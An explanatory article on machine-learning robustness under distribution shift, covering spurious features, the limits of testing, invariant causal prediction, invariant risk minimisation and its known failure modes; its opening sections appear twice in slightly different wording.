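# Testing deployed models under unpredictable distribution shift: invariance-based and extrapolation-based methods

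## Why ordinary test scores do not predict performance under changed conditions

A machine-learning model maps an input, such as a photograph, to a prediction, such as the name of the animal in it. Developers fit the model to examples with known correct answers (labels), and before release they estimate its accuracy on labelled examples that they kept out of training. This estimate is reliable in use only if the new data come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of input appear as often as before, with the same labels. The distribution often changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a biologist moves a camera to another valley. Such a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use is called distribution shift.

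Ordinary testing misses these differences because developers almost always draw the held-out set at random from the same pool of samples as the training set (Lohn, 2020, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*). Anything peculiar about that pool therefore appears in both sets.

The standard illustration is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. Suppose most cows in a photo collection stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and it will do just as well on held-out photos because they have the same backgrounds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes grass detection as a successful but unintended way to solve the task, but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

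Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photos of cows in pastures and on beaches to a commercial recognition service. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", at 99% confidence. For one of the beach photos, the top five labels all described the scenery, apart from "no person". They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's movement or heat. A network trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine others, although the region and the mix of species were much the same. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The error rate at the new locations went from about 2.2 to 2.5 times the rate at the original ones, so the scenery around the animal probably doesn't explain the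 whole gap.

Making models larger has not solved the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models that link images to text. Where only model size varied, larger models gained 2.6% on average on ImageNet, a standard photo benchmark, but lost 4.2% on the group of images they handled worst in UrbanCars, a benchmark for misleading correlations. More training data and better-curated data did help.

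### Environments, risk and kinds of shift

An environment (many papers write "domain") is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, camera, region or year. The risk of a model f in environment e is its expected loss there, Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is the input and Y is the label. The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. Ordinary training uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means pooling the data from all training environments and choosing the model with the lowest average loss. Worst-case risk is the highest risk over a stated set of possible distributions.

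A small example from Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, shows how ERM and ordinary testing go wrong together. Let X₁ be a random number with variance 1. The label is Y = X₁ + noise, and a further input is X₂ = β·Y + noise, with both noises also of variance 1. The number β belongs to the environment, and the two training environments have β = 10 and β = 20. Now compare two rules by their mean squared error:

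| Rule for predicting Y | Risk at β = 10 | Risk at β = 20 | Risk at β = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 · X₂ | 0.32 | 0.08 | 338 |

On held-out data from the two training environments, the X₂ rule outperforms the alternative by a factor of five, and more data from those environments would not reverse the result. The scores are accurate for those environments, but they don't measure performance under changed conditions. Like the grass, X₂ is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in some environments and fails or reverses in others.

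Distribution shifts are classified by what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the relation of label to input, P(Y | X), does not. For example, a camera may take more night pictures, but a given picture still shows the same animal. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. Under label shift, the labels change in frequency while each class keeps its typical inputs. The classification depends on what counts as the input. Moving cows to the beach is covariate shift if the input is the whole picture, because a picture of a cow still shows a cow. For a model that uses only the background colour, it is concept shift, because beige used to indicate a camel and now can also indicate a cow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, calls it the most common mistake to name a shift without checking whether the assumed stability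 is plausible.

How far the inputs move also matters. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift support-extending if it brings inputs from outside the training support. A model of electricity demand fitted to days between 0 and 30 °C encounters such a shift on the first day at 38 °C. The training data contain no examples of days that hot, whereas they would still contain relevant examples if hot days only became more common within the old range.

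### Two strategies, and two meanings of extrapolation

One strategy is to look for relationships that stay the same across data sources. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) note that developers usually shuffle their data, which destroys the record of how the data vary from source to source. Keeping the sources separate, as distinct training environments, preserves this record. If 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country's photos and 90% in another's, the link between cows and green is strong but varies by country, whereas the link between cows and cow shapes does not. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, on the assumption that it will stay the same in new ones. Two environments that hardly differ give little support for this assumption, because many relationships will be the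 same in both by accident.

The other strategy extends what the training data show to conditions outside the observed range. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) assumes that later shifts will be similar in kind to the differences among the training environments but may be larger. Suppose a cow detector has a risk of 0.05 where 90% of cows stand on pasture and 0.10 where 80% do. If only that proportion varies, risk is a linear function of it, and the risk where 10% of cows stand on pasture is 8 × 0.10 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.45. Risk extrapolation means projecting measured risks in this way, along the direction in which the training environments differ. Training can then aim to flatten the slope. A model whose risk is equal at 80% and 90% has probably stopped relying on grass, so this strategy overlaps with the invariance-based one.

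Function extrapolation means predicting the label itself for inputs outside the training support, and it can start from a single environment. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the sine curve between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3% inside that window and 156% between π and 3π. An otherwise identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Scores from inside the window can't distinguish the two networks, which differ because the modeller chose to treat the curve as periodic in the second. The data in the window don't require that choice, since a polynomial fits them nearly as well. Christiansen and colleagues prove that some strong assumption of this sort is unavoidable once a shift extends the support.

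### Why no test can cover every shift

If the later distribution may be anything at all, a classifier's test score, say 95%, puts no limits on its later accuracy. Every input could arrive with the label the classifier outputs, making its accuracy 100%, or every input could arrive with some other label, making it 0%. Mixtures of these two cases give every value in between. This is true for any classifier and any test score, and a better test would not change it.

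Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution are not enough to determine a model's accuracy on it. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that even if we know the labelled training distribution and the new input distribution perfectly, we cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy without further assumptions that specify the new P(Y | X), so no single method of estimating accuracy works for all kinds of shift.

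Suppose half the training photos show cows and half show camels. 90% of the cows and 30% of the camels stand on grass, and the rest stand on sand. A classifier that labels every grass photo "cow" and every sand photo "camel" is right 80% of the time. In a new batch of unlabelled photos, 36% show grass, down from 60%. What is the classifier's accuracy on the new batch?

- Under covariate shift, three quarters of grass photos still show cows and seven eighths of sand photos still show camels. Accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875, or 83%.
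- Under label shift, cows still stand on grass 90% of the time and camels 30%, so cows must have fallen to a tenth of the photos. Accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 72%.
- Under unrestricted concept shift it can be anything from 0 to 100%.

The same photos are consistent with all three answers. Collecting a million more would determine the 36% to several decimal places but would not show which answer is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point in general form.

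I think shifts in most deployments are not arbitrary, which is why testing is worth doing. For example, nobody deliberately relabels cows to make a classifier fail. But we can't infer from the test score that conditions will change only in certain ways. That assumption has to rest on knowledge of the deployment setting, such as the hospital or the camera.

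## Why ordinary test scores do not predict performance under changed conditions

A machine-learning model maps an input, such as a photograph, to a prediction, such as the name of the animal in it. Developers train the model on examples whose correct answers (labels) they already know, and before release they estimate its accuracy on labelled examples that they kept out of training. The estimate holds in use only if the new data come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of input appear equally often and have the same labels. Often the data change, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a biologist moves a camera to another valley. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use is called distribution shift.

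Ordinary testing misses these differences because the held-out set shares the training set's peculiarities. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that developers almost always draw the held-out set at random from the same pool of samples as the training set.

The standard example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. Suppose most of the cows in a photo collection stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and it will do just as well on held-out photos because they have the same backgrounds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes grass detection as a successful but unintended way of solving the task. It fails when the background changes, as in a photo of a cow on a beach.

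In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photos of cows. Its top label for a cow in a pasture was "cow", at 99% confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included no animal. They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's movement or heat. A network trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine others, although the region and the mix of species were much the same. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them rose slightly, so the scenery around the animal probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

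Larger models have not solved the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models that link images to text. When only model size varied, larger models gained 2.6% on average on ImageNet, a standard photo benchmark, but lost 4.2% on the group of images where accuracy was lowest in UrbanCars, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on misleading correlations. More training data and better-curated data did help.

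### Environments, risk and kinds of shift

An environment, often called a "domain", is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, camera, region or year. The risk of a model f in environment e is its expected loss there, Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is the input, Y is the label, and the loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. Ordinary training uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the data from all training environments and chooses the model with the lowest average loss. Worst-case risk is the highest risk over a stated set of possible distributions.

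A small example from Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, shows how ERM and ordinary testing go wrong together. Let X₁ be a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is Y = X₁ + noise, and a further input is X₂ = β·Y + noise, with both noises also of variance 1. The number β belongs to the environment, and the two training environments have β = 10 and β = 20. Two simple rules for predicting Y then have these mean squared errors:

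| Rule for predicting Y | Risk at β = 10 | Risk at β = 20 | Risk at β = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 · X₂ | 0.32 | 0.08 | 338 |

On held-out data from the two training environments, the X₂ rule performs better by a factor of five, and more data of that kind would not reverse the result. The measurement is accurate but covers the wrong environments. Like the grass, X₂ is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in some environments and fails or reverses in others.

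Types of distribution shift differ in what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the relation of label to input, P(Y | X), does not. For example, a camera may take more night pictures, but a given picture still shows the same animal. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. Under label shift, the frequency of labels changes while each class keeps its typical inputs. The classification depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole picture, moving cows to the beach is covariate shift, because a picture of a cow still shows a cow. The same move is concept shift for a model that has kept only the background colour, because beige used to mean camel and can now mean cow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, says the most common mistake is naming a shift without checking whether the part assumed to be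 stable plausibly is.

How far the inputs move also matters. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, call a shift support-extending if it introduces inputs outside the training support. An electricity demand model trained only on days between 0 and 30 °C undergoes such a shift when the temperature first reaches 38 °C. The training data contain no examples at that temperature, whereas they would still contain examples of hot days if those only became more common within the old range.

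### Two strategies, and two meanings of extrapolation

One strategy is to look for relationships that stay the same across data sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that developers usually shuffle their data, which destroys the record of how the data vary from source to source. Developers can use that record if they keep the sources, or environments, separate. For example, if 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country's photos and 90% in another's, the link between cows and green is strong but varies, while the link between cows and cow shapes stays the same. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. This approach assumes that relationships that were stable across the training environments will remain stable in new ones. Two environments that hardly differ give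 little support for that assumption, because many relationships will be the same in both by accident.

The other strategy extrapolates from the training data to conditions outside the observed range. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) assumes that later shifts will resemble the differences among the training environments in kind but may be larger. Suppose a cow detector has a risk of 0.05 where 90% of cows stand on pasture and 0.10 where 80% do. If only that proportion varies, risk is a linear function of it, and the risk where 10% of cows stand on pasture is 8 × 0.10 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.45. Risk extrapolation means projecting measured risks in this way, along the direction in which the training environments differ. One can then train the model to flatten this slope. A model with equal risk at 80% and 90% may well have stopped relying on grass, so this strategy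 overlaps with the invariance-based one.

Function extrapolation means predicting the label for inputs outside the training support, and it can be done with data from a single environment. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the sine curve between −π and π. Its relative error was 0.3% inside that window and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both places. Scores from inside the window therefore cannot distinguish the two networks. They perform differently outside it because the modeller chose to treat the curve as periodic in the second network. A finite, noisy sample from the window may not show whether that choice is correct, because a polynomial fits there nearly as well. Christiansen and colleagues prove that strong assumptions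 about the function are necessary once a shift extends the support.

### Why no test can cover every shift

If the later distribution can be anything at all, a classifier's test score places no limits on its later accuracy. A classifier that scores 95% on a test could later have an accuracy of 100%, if every input comes with the label the classifier outputs, or 0%, if every input comes with some other label. Mixtures of these two distributions give every accuracy in between.

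*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlabelled inputs from the new distribution are not enough to determine a model's accuracy on it. Even an analyst who knows the labelled training distribution and the new input distribution perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only by making further assumptions that determine the new P(Y | X), so no single method of estimating accuracy works for all kinds of shift.

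Suppose half the training photos show cows and half show camels. 90% of the cows and 30% of the camels stand on grass, and the rest are on sand. A classifier that labels every grass photo "cow" and every sand photo "camel" is right on 80% of the training photos. In a new batch of unlabelled photos, only 36% show grass, down from 60% in training. What is the classifier's accuracy on the new batch?

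- Under covariate shift, three quarters of grass photos still show cows and seven eighths of sand photos still show camels. Accuracy is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.875, or 83%.
- Under label shift, cows still stand on grass 90% of the time and camels 30%, so cows must have fallen to a tenth of the photos. Accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 72%.
- Under unrestricted concept shift it can be anything from 0 to 100%.

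The same photos are consistent with all of these answers. Collecting a million more would let us estimate the 36% to another decimal place or two, but it wouldn't show which answer is right. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point in general form.

Real shifts are not arbitrary (a cow is still labelled a cow), which is why testing is worth doing at all. But the belief that the future will differ only in certain ways has to come from knowledge of the setting, such as the hospital or the camera, and not from the test score. Every test protocol therefore makes an assumption about which shifts can happen, whether or not its designers write it down.

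Assuming a particular kind of shift may not be enough to predict a model's accuracy under it. Garg and colleagues note that if P(Y | X) stays the same and the new inputs all lie within the old support, one can estimate the new accuracy by reweighting each old test example according to how much more common its input has become. This doesn't work for inputs outside the old support, because there are no old test examples to reweight. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a related result for training. Even under covariate shift, and even if some available classifier does well on both distributions, a learner can have an error above one half, with probability above one half, when the two input distributions are too far apart. A usable assumption therefore has to specify both what stays fixed and how much the rest can change.

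### Better models, predictable models and guaranteed models

The question "Does it work under distribution shift?" can be about a training method, a measurement or a guarantee, and a positive answer for one does not imply a positive answer for the others.

To find out whether a training method yields better models, researchers can train many models with it and many without, then compare them on shifted data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that no method had brought a large improvement across all settings. Even if a method were clearly better on average, that result would not show how a particular hospital's model will perform next year.

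The operator needs to know whether the method's criterion predicts a given model's performance elsewhere. The criterion is whatever quantity the developers train or select for, such as the gap between risks in the training environments. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows how a criterion can fail to predict the performance of corrected models. The study selected these models by their average accuracy across groups on validation data. That accuracy consistently overestimated test performance, and on the more complex datasets it sometimes favored the wrong settings. This was partly because each minority group had only two examples in all but one dataset, and a long enough search will find a model that gets both right by luck.

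Held-out accuracy is also an unreliable criterion for choosing models that will face shifted data. Across many models, higher accuracy on the training distribution tends to accompany higher accuracy on shifted data, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern is often an artefact of averaging over very different examples. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an account of the same work, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, which a high overall average hid. The pattern also doesn't help in choosing between models with equal scores. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents training pipelines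 in which arbitrary choices leave the held-out score unchanged but substantially alter performance in a new domain.

A bound is a stronger claim than a prediction because it states, with a given confidence, that the risk is at most r under every distribution in a set. Lohn compared AI error rates with the failure rates that safety standards allow. A classifier that processes ten images per second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to achieve one failure per thousand hours, the least demanding level in aviation. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would require classifying roughly 100 million labelled images without an error, and the result would hold only for the distribution the images came from.

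A model whose performance is more predictable can also perform worse. In the example with β, the X₁ rule has higher risk than the X₂ rule in both training environments, but its risk is 1.00 for any value of β. An operator who has to promise a level of performance would therefore prefer the X₁ rule.

### Evaluation with labelled data, unlabelled data or none

Yu and colleagues sort evaluation methods by what data the evaluator has from the new distribution. With labelled data, the evaluator can do performance testing, which means running the model and counting errors. Designing the test is difficult because the evaluator has to decide how to divide a dataset into environments and keep test data from leaking in through pretraining or the choice of model.

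An evaluator who has only unlabelled data from the new conditions must predict the model's performance. A typical method, from Garg and colleagues, finds a confidence threshold such that the share of old examples below it equals the model's error rate on the old data. The share of new examples below that threshold is the predicted error rate. On their benchmarks, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The method is weak when a model relies on the background, because a model that identifies cows by grass can be as confident about a cow on sand as about a camel. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which benchmarks such prediction methods, reports that they fail on datasets where an attribute has a strong spurious correlation with the class.

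With no data from the new distribution, what remains is to examine properties of the model or its training data that might go with good generalisation, such as invariance across environments or stability under small changes. Yu and colleagues call this intrinsic property characterisation. (For time series, Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*, use a coarser division, into extrinsic evaluation on shifted test sets and intrinsic evaluation of the model's internal characteristics.)

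Before release, an operator has no data from unforeseen shifts, so the usual approach is to test the model on labelled data from some other shift and treat the result as a stand-in. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested how well one stand-in represents another. They fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then ran them on seven test sets from other sources. OPT 30B, the largest model in one of the two families they studied, scored 86.0% on one of these sets and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After controlling for accuracy on the original task, they found that doing better on one set went with doing better on a second set for some models and with doing worse for others. For these models, passing one shifted test set was therefore weak evidence about performance on another. The study covers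 a single task and no model above 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks or larger models.

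## Training on relationships that stay the same across environments

Developers building an invariant predictor must distinguish stable features from spurious ones using only the training environments. Statisticians first worked out how to do this for tables with a modest number of named columns. Machine-learning researchers later adapted the idea to neural networks that take raw inputs such as pixels.

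### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced invariant causal prediction in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. They assume that some set of inputs has the same linear relation to the label Y in every environment, and that the noise is independent of those inputs and has the same distribution everywhere. Anything else may change between environments. The direct causes of Y form such a set, as long as no environment changes how Y is generated.

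In data from gene-knockout experiments, one gene's activity varied more in the knockout samples than in the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Peters and colleagues accounted for a second gene's activity, so the second gene is a candidate cause of the first gene's activity.

The method works by elimination:

1. Choose a set of inputs and fit one linear regression of Y on them, using the data from all environments.
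2. Compute the residuals, which are the actual values of Y minus the predicted ones. Reject the set if their mean or variance in any environment differs significantly from that in the others.
3. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty one. Keep only the inputs that belong to every set not rejected.

Take the earlier example with β, where Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = β·Y + noise. Suppose that the variance of X₁ now also differs between the two training environments, at 1 in the first and 4 in the second. With plenty of data, the four possible sets fare as follows:

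| Inputs in the regression | Environment with β = 10 | Environment with β = 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Y has variance 2 | Y has variance 5 | Rejected |
| X₁ | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Not rejected |
| X₂ | Coefficient 0.100 | Coefficient 0.050 | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | Coefficient on X₂ 0.099 | Coefficient on X₂ 0.050 | Rejected |

The method keeps X₁. If X₁ had the same variance in both environments, so would Y, and the empty set would pass the test too. The empty set and {X₁} have no inputs in common, so the method would keep none. It can identify X₁ as a cause only if the distribution of X₁ differs between environments.

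Peters and colleagues prove that, with tests at the 5% level, the method has at most a 5% chance of keeping any input from outside the true set. This holds because the true set is among the sets tested, and a valid test rejects it at most 5% of the time. Whenever the true set passes, step 3 removes every input outside it. The analyst doesn't need to know what changed between the environments. The list tends to be shorter when data are scarce, and it is empty when there is only one environment.

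But the guarantee doesn't limit how many real causes the method can miss, and a predictor that leaves them out can perform poorly. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, the method rejected most inputs as causes, which led to large errors in the weights on the real causes.

Merging two environments preserves the guarantee but may shorten the list. Splitting one dataset into environments is safe only if the splitting variable is not an effect of Y. A hospital that predicts surgical complications could split its records by admission date, but not by length of stay, because complications lengthen stays.

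The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs give about a million sets. Photographs have hundreds of thousands of inputs, and no fixed set of pixels causes the label.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for inputs of this kind. They divide the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The objective has two levels:

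minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The sum on the first line is the ERM objective, which rewards accurate predictions and so rules out features that carry no information. The second line is the invariance constraint, which contains a separate minimisation for each environment. For the usual loss functions, this constraint requires examples with the same features to have the same average label in every environment. In the earlier cow example, the animal's shape meets this condition but the background colour does not.

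Solving a minimisation inside a minimisation is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. In this version, IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is just the number 1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The slope measures how multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above 1 would change the risk in environment e. A non-zero slope means that rescaling the outputs would reduce that risk, so the predictor is not the best one for that environment. The penalty has weight λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary ERM.

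### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables. X₁ has variance s, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance s, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The number s belongs to the environment. The best coefficient on X₁ alone is always 1. On X₂ alone it is s/(s + ½), and a regression on both gives 1/(s + 1) for X₁ and s/(s + 1) for X₂. For training environments with s = 1 and s = 4:

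| Inputs | Coefficients at s = 1 | Coefficients at s = 4 | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The noise in X₂ stays the same while the spread of Y grows with s, so X₂ should get more weight when s is large. Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient in both environments, but it has the highest risk in both.

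With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM learns 0.29·X₁ + 0.71·X₂, which has risks of 0.59 and 0.84. As in the example with β, this rule can fail badly when the relation between X₂ and Y changes.

The IRMv1 penalty can detect the problem from the training environments alone. For the ERM rule, the slope is +0.61 at s = 1 and −0.61 at s = 4. The rule's outputs are too large at s = 1 and too small at s = 4, and the two errors cancel in the pooled data. Only two linear rules, X₁ and the constant 0, have a slope of zero in both environments. The constant has twice the risk of X₁, so minimizing the ERM term selects X₁.

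Several other approaches fail on this example. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising the highest training risk instead of the average amounts to giving the environments different weights. No choice of weights brings the coefficient on X₂ below 0.5. Looking for features with the same distribution in both environments would exclude X₁, whose variance changes. Invariant causal prediction also rejects X₁, because its residuals have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. IRM allows the noise to vary as long as the best prediction for a given X₁ stays the same.

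### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from the MNIST handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, flipped a random quarter of the labels, and coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the final label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

A classifier that uses only shape can be right 75% of the time in every environment. One that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. The design needs the flipped labels because, without them, shape would determine the label completely and a network could reach zero error without using colour.

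In the original experiment, IRMv1 scored 67% in the test environment and ERM scored 17%. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the IRMv1 settings were those that did best in a comparison that included the test environment. The result therefore shows that good settings exist, but a developer without test data might not have found them.

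### How many environments IRM needs

Two environments are enough in both examples, but each example has only one spurious feature. For linear models, the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 features, the minimum is 100 environments.

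Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for the number of training environments IRM needs in a simple model of classification. Each example has invariant and environmental features, all normally distributed around averages that depend on the label. The averages of the environmental features also differ between environments. The classifier receives a mixture of all the features. If the mixture is linear and the data are unlimited, the best solution to IRM's objective is the best invariant predictor when there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, or an equal number, the best solution relies on environmental features and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor, unless the averages happen to line up.

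This happens because spurious features can combine into one that looks invariant. Suppose a cow detector receives a score for grass and a score for blue sky, equally noisy. In the first country, the grass score averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the sky score averages +3 for cows and −3 for camels. In the second country, the averages are ±3 for grass and ±1 for sky. Each score's relation to the label changes between countries, but their sum averages +4 for cows and −4 for camels in both. IRM therefore does not rule out the sum, which will mislead the detector in a third country where cows stand on sand under grey skies.

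A third training country might show that this particular sum is spurious, but a third spurious feature would then allow a new combination that stays the same across all three countries. Photographs probably contain far more background details than any dataset has labelled environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM can fail on nonlinear mixtures unless the training environments roughly cover the range of possible environments. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs typical of the training environments and switches to the ERM solution everywhere else. By their formula, with 100 environmental features it can match the invariant predictor on all but about four training examples in a million, so its IRM penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training environments, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations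 are reversed strongly enough there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

The proof shows that such a predictor exists but not that training would produce it, and Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Still, the result suggests that invariance is hard to verify by collecting more data from the training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues calculate that the number of examples needed to distinguish this predictor from a truly invariant one grows exponentially with the number of environmental features.

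### When IRMv1 accepts a spurious feature

IRMv1 can fail even with an unlimited number of environments, because its penalty is weaker than the constraint it replaces. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁, which stands for shape, equals Y but with its sign flipped 10% of the time. X₂, which stands for colour, is Y with its sign flipped with probability β. The training environments have β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, so shape is the better cue even in training. Using half the squared error as the loss, they compared three rules:

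| Rule | Output for X₁ = +1, X₂ = +1 | Output for X₁ = +1, X₂ = −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(Reversing both inputs reverses the sign of the output.)

The IRMv1 rule depends on colour even more than the ERM rule does, and it has the highest loss when the colours reverse. Under squared loss, the slope is zero when the average of f·Y equals the average of f², where f is the rule's output. For the IRMv1 rule, both averages are 0.831 − 0.661β, so the penalty is zero in every environment and does not prevent the rule from relying on colour. But the same output goes with different labels in different environments. When both bits are +1, the rule always outputs 0.96, while the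 true average of Y is 0.95 at β = 0.2 and 0 at β = 0.9. Adding any number of training environments with β below 0.28 leads to the same rule.

The effect was milder when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these probabilities. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, close to the loss from always outputting 0. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed shape and colour separately.

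Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure to the same equation. Both of its sides depend on the environment, so it can hold in every environment without any quantity staying constant across them. They propose requiring the average of f·Y to be the same in all environments. For linear problems, they prove that this removes every spurious feature if the training environments outnumber the spurious features and differ enough. But they assume that the distribution of labels stays the same across environments. In the linear example with s, the average of X₁·Y is s, so their requirement would exclude the X₁ rule, which is correct.

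Sampling noise creates a different problem, because in a finite sample there may be no useful predictor that is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which a strict version of the IRMv1 constraint leads to the correct rule. When they changed the flip probabilities by at most 0.005, about as much as sampling might, the same constraint led to a rule that always outputs 0. In practice, λ therefore has to be large enough to suppress spurious features but not so large that the penalty responds to chance differences, and they knew of no principled way to choose it.

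### Losing useful features

A strong penalty can also remove stable, useful features. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this over-invariance. The model keeps only some of the invariant features, which predict the label as well as the full set in training but not in a new environment. If every cow in the training photos has horns, a detector that relies on horns alone will do as well in training as one that also uses hooves and udders, but it will fail on hornless cows.

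To look for the effect, they trained small networks on artificial data with eight invariant and eight spurious inputs, then measured how strongly each network responded to different groups of invariant inputs. Networks trained with IRMv1, or with a form of risk extrapolation, responded much less to some groups than to others. The groups also differed in noise, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference.

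The proposed remedy adds a loss that trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same example and different features to different examples. This improved test accuracy on Colored MNIST by at most about one percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. The gain on one language test was nearly four points.

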